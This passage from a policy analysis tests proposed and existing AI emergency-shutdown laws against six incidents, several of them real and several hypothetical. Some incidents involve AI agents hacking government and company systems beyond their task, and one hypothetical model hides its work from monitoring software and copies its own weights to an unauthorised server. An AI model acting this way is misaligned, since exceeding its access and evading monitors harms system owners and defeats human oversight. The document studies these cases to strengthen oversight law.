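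A clause making the AI law exclusive would not prevent informal pressure, such as the request to OpenAI, and it could make an outdated definition much more dangerous. If the law covers only models that cost over $100 million to train, and a cheaper one causes a crisis, officials might have no lawful way to stop it. Drafters could reduce that risk by making the law exclusive only for systems that meet its definition. Officials could still use older powers for everything else, perhaps for only a few days unless a court or the legislature agreed to more.

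The proposals do little to address the overlap with existing powers. Anthropic's draft would leave federal export controls in place, so a model's developer could win in court under the draft and still receive an export-control letter the same day. NC12 would add a shutdown power to a bill that already lets ministers issue directions that could isolate an AI model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. None of the main provisions described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) removes any of the Commerce Department's powers. A legislator who supports the bill because of what happened in June should therefore insist on an express exclusivity clause or amend the export-control statute.

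## Running real and imagined incidents through the texts

A committee can test a draft emergency law before a crisis by applying it to real and hypothetical incidents. Drafters usually test it only on the one incident they have in mind, and the draft usually passes, so they would learn more from incidents they hadn't considered.

### The procedure

1. List some incidents, including several that the drafters did not have in mind. Note what happened in each and when officials learned of it.
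2. Before reading the law, decide whether officials should have ordered somebody to stop, restrict or isolate the AI system, given what they could have known at the time.
3. Read the law and record whether it would have let them give that order. Copy out the words that settle the point. If two competent lawyers could disagree, write "unclear".
4. Count the missed cases, where officials should have acted but the law gave them no power, and the false alarms, where the law would have allowed an order that they should not have given.
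5. Change one fact and repeat.

Reviewers have to judge how serious each incident was before they read the laws. Someone who has just learned that a law covers only data centres may start to think that incidents elsewhere were not so serious.

The example below uses four texts: NC12, the AI Kill Switch Act, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act and American export-control letters. Three of the six incidents are real, and the exercise treats each of them as if it had happened where the law being tested applies, so the company and its victims are British for the two British texts and American for the two American ones. Otherwise many of the results would depend only on where OpenAI has its head office.

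### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password.

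The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

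OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia 29 days later, in an email sent at 2:42 am on 10 September to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon and spent several days checking it. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials were told nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach.

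Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. OpenAI apologised on 28 September.

In November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that did not "rapidly" report cyber incidents or that refused independent checks of their models (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Albanese said the incident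 was completely unacceptable but its direct effects were minor. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

A shutdown power would have been useless for most of this time, because no minister knew there was anything to shut down. A reporting duty would have shortened part of the delay. If the AI Kill Switch Act had covered the breach and its 15-day deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But the deadline runs from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so it would not have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI recorded this one.

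### When officials should have acted

By September, the breach in the Medicare case was long over and had done little damage, so the government needed information and repairs rather than an order to stop a model.

The answer for the June jailbreak dispute is also no, although the case is closer. Officials could reasonably have paused Anthropic's models for a few days while somebody checked the claim, but not for 18 days.

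After the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI models escaped a hacking test and broke into another company, officials should have suspended similar tests for a short time. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then, an order could not have stopped the intrusion, but a company that had overlooked days of hacking by its own models could give little assurance about its next test.

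The other three incidents are imaginary.

**The internal model.** A large AI company earns billions from its older models but uses a new one only for its own research and gives nobody outside the company access. After some weeks, its engineers discover that the model has been hiding some of its work from the monitoring software and has copied its own weights to a server it had no permission to use. Managers want to keep it running because the research is going well. Officials should suspend it until somebody independent has examined it.

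**The hospital attack.** A company publishes a capable model that anyone can download. Criminals retrain it to remove its safeguards and run copies on 3,000 private computers, many without the owners' knowledge. The copies lock the records of 40 hospitals, which cancel operations, so officials should act at once.

**The frozen payments.** In this imagined case, a dozen banks use AI agents, bought from five different companies, to trade and to manage the cash that settles the trades. Each bank has told its agent to protect the bank's reserves by delaying outgoing payments whenever incoming money is late. One morning a few payments arrive late, so some agents delay their own, which makes payments to other banks late too. By noon wages and card payments have stopped across the country, although every agent has followed its instructions. Officials should order the banks to switch the agents off.

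### The results

| Incident | Should officials have acted? | NC12 | AI Kill Switch Act | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Export-control letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Missed case | Unclear | Missed case | Missed case |
| June jailbreak dispute | No, beyond a few days | Correct | Correct | Unclear | False alarm |
| Medicare breach | No | Correct | Unclear | Correct | Correct |
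| Internal model | Yes | Missed case | Correct | Unclear | Missed case |
| Hospital attack | Yes | Missed case | Missed case | Correct | Missed case |
| Frozen payments | Yes | Unclear | Missed case | Correct | Missed case |
| **Missed cases** | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **False alarms** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unclear** | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Part 2 has the fewest errors, between one and three depending on how the unclear cases turn out. The AI Kill Switch Act has between two and four, NC12 has three or four, and the export-control letters have five. The ranges for Part 2 and the Kill Switch Act overlap, so a reader who resolves the unclear cases differently could rank the Kill Switch Act first.

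### The words that decide the NC12 results

NC12 does not cover the internal model, because UK Parliament's text requires that someone has "made [it] available", and nobody has done so outside the company. It also does not cover the hospital attack, because the system must be "used or deployed by a data centre" and the copies are running in people's homes and offices.

The Hugging Face models were being tested, so the same phrase about availability probably excludes them. Even if it did not, a minister would struggle to show that a break-in at one technology company "poses a catastrophic risk".

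Whether the frozen payments are covered depends on the phrase "security or operational compromise". Nobody has hacked the payment system, and its computers are working. A minister could argue that a system that no longer delivers wages is compromised in its operation, while the banks could argue that it is processing exactly the payments they have sent. The system may also not be a "relevant" one, because Britain's existing network security rules leave banks to the financial regulators.

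The clause rightly excludes the Medicare breach, because it requires that there "is" a compromise when the minister acts and because the breach's direct effects were far from catastrophic.

These results mainly strengthen the objection that emergency laws prepare for the wrong crisis. NC12 is designed for a widely available AI system in a British data centre that helps to compromise a network, and none of the six incidents quite fits that description. The results give less support to the objection about outdated definitions, because the clause would have missed the internal model even on the day it was drafted.

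### The words that decide the Kill Switch Act results

The AI Kill Switch Act does best on the case of the internal model. The U.S. House bill covers "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, and the model has concealed its work during ordinary use. The result in the table is based on the assumption that the company meets the bill's revenue test through its older models. The drafters could remove any doubt about this by counting revenue from all of a company's covered systems together.

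Detecting concealment may also get harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Officials would also have to hear about the concealment from the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover OpenAI's recent agent incidents.

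The two unclear results depend on the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face models were taking a test, but they did the damage outside it. The exclusion may not apply to the Medicare breach at all. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models accessed the government websites during "internal training and evaluation". Evaluation is a kind of testing but training is not, so if the breach happened during training, the government could argue that the agent had lost control in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the bill's examples. It would still have to show that the agent acted against an instruction or pursued an unintended goal, and researching medical spending was the intended goal. Any order would also have to suit the "immediacy" of the incident, which was low after three months.

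The bill covers the hospital attack but not the people who could stop it. It applies to conduct that is unintended by "a developer or operator" and does at least $100 million of damage. The criminals operating the copies intended the attack, but the model's developer did not, which is enough because the definition uses "or". But an order to the developer would not stop the 3,000 copies. If a university had released the model purely for academic use, the Secretary might have nobody to order, because the bill exempts technology that an organisation offers for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only".

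The bill does not cover the frozen payments because it refers to "unintended" conduct by a particular technology. Each agent delayed payments exactly as its bank had instructed, and only the combined effect was unexpected.

Both missed cases strengthen the objection that the bill prepares for the wrong crisis, since the bill is written for one company's product going wrong under that company's control. The Medicare result also gives some support to the objection that the bar for use is too low. A loss of control can qualify without any minimum level of harm, so an intrusion with minor effects could justify an order, though only a small one.

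### The older powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act easily covers the hospital attack and the frozen payments, because its list of harms includes disruption of "services relating to health" and of "a supply of money". It does not matter who owns the computers or whether the agents are obedient.

It works less well when no harm is visible. A minister could argue that the internal model "may cause" almost any of the listed harms, but would also have to declare that regulations are urgently needed, and the company would answer that the model had been running for weeks without hurting anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion probably fails the "serious damage" test, because it was over and had affected too little. In the jailbreak dispute, a minister who believed the government's account might have been satisfied that a serious cyber-attack was close. But Parliament would have had to vote for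 the regulations for a mistake to last as long as the American one did.

The general law therefore also faces a version of the wrong-crisis objection. It suits an emergency that people can already see, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns the period before an emergency becomes visible.

Export-control letters perform worst because they restrict only transfers to foreign recipients. A letter would not stop American researchers from using the internal model or American banks from running their agents, and it would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from repeating the hacking test the next morning. Letters also fail against the published model, because export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can already download. A letter worked in only one of the six incidents, and in that one officials should not have kept the models off for so long.

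That result strengthens two objections, but they apply here to export control, an existing power, rather than to a dedicated emergency law. The concept of an export fits AI badly, and "unacceptable risk" sets a low bar. Lieu makes a similar complaint about the June order, calling export control a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He presents the episode as a reason to pass his bill, but the bill's emergency power would not have applied either. If he thinks the government was right to intervene in June, he should count the episode as a case his bill fails to cover.

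### Changing one assumption

Suppose the banks' agents run in a data centre in Dublin instead of London. A British minister can't close a building in Ireland, so NC12's unclear result becomes a missed case. Part 2 still works, because the minister can order the British banks to disconnect the agents. A law that allows orders to an AI system's users as well as its host depends much less on where the computers are.

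Moving the internal model abroad has the opposite effect on the export-control letters. If the American company wants to transfer the weights to servers in Norway, that is an export in the ordinary sense and the Commerce Department can require a licence, so a missed case becomes a correct result. The Kill Switch Act's result stays the same wherever the servers are, because the order goes to the company. If the developer had never sold a model, however, the bill would not cover it, and the result would become a missed case.

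A change in what officials know can change the verdict without changing the law's reach. If the Australian government had discovered the Medicare breach while it was happening, it should have ordered OpenAI to stop the agent immediately. With the wording of all three laws unchanged, NC12 would then have had a fourth missed case, Part 2 probably a second, and the export-control letters a fifth.

### What the counts cannot tell a reader

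The six incidents were hand-picked, so the table doesn't show that NC12 would miss half of all AI emergencies. The choice of incidents also affects which law looks worst. If a seventh involved foreign intelligence officers using a commercial American model to plan an attack, export control would fit well, but the Kill Switch Act might not apply until people had died, since the model would be doing what its users intended. NC12 has no false alarms in the table, but adding one more case, such as the criminals who polish an email with a chatbot, could change that.

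A committee can reduce this problem by asking the bill's opponents to supply half of the incidents. Supporters will tend to choose cases that the bill covers, and opponents will look for harmless systems that it covers by mistake.

Readers will also disagree about the verdicts. Someone who trusts the government's account of the jailbreak would say officials were right to withdraw the models. The export-control letters would then have four errors instead of five, NC12 would have four missed cases instead of three, and the Kill Switch Act would have three instead of two. It helps to have several people write down their verdicts separately before they discuss them. If they split evenly on an incident, the committee has found a policy question that cannot be settled by better drafting.

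The count also weights all errors equally. Failing to stop an attack on 40 hospitals would be far worse than suspending one company's tests for a week without good reason, so a single score should weight each error by the harm it would do.

A correct result means only that an official could lawfully give an order, which might still fail. Officials must first trace the incident to its source, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, and in the Hugging Face case even the developer did not know for about a week that its agent was responsible. Companies may also delay complying. The Kill Switch Act allows a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. That maximum is more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its technology, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The government could ask a court to enforce the order,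 but that would take more time.

Part 2 gives the correct result for the hospital attack, but it is the least reassuring of the correct results. Ministers could make regulations within hours requiring every owner in the country to disconnect infected computers, but most of the 3,000 owners would not know that the regulations applied to them.
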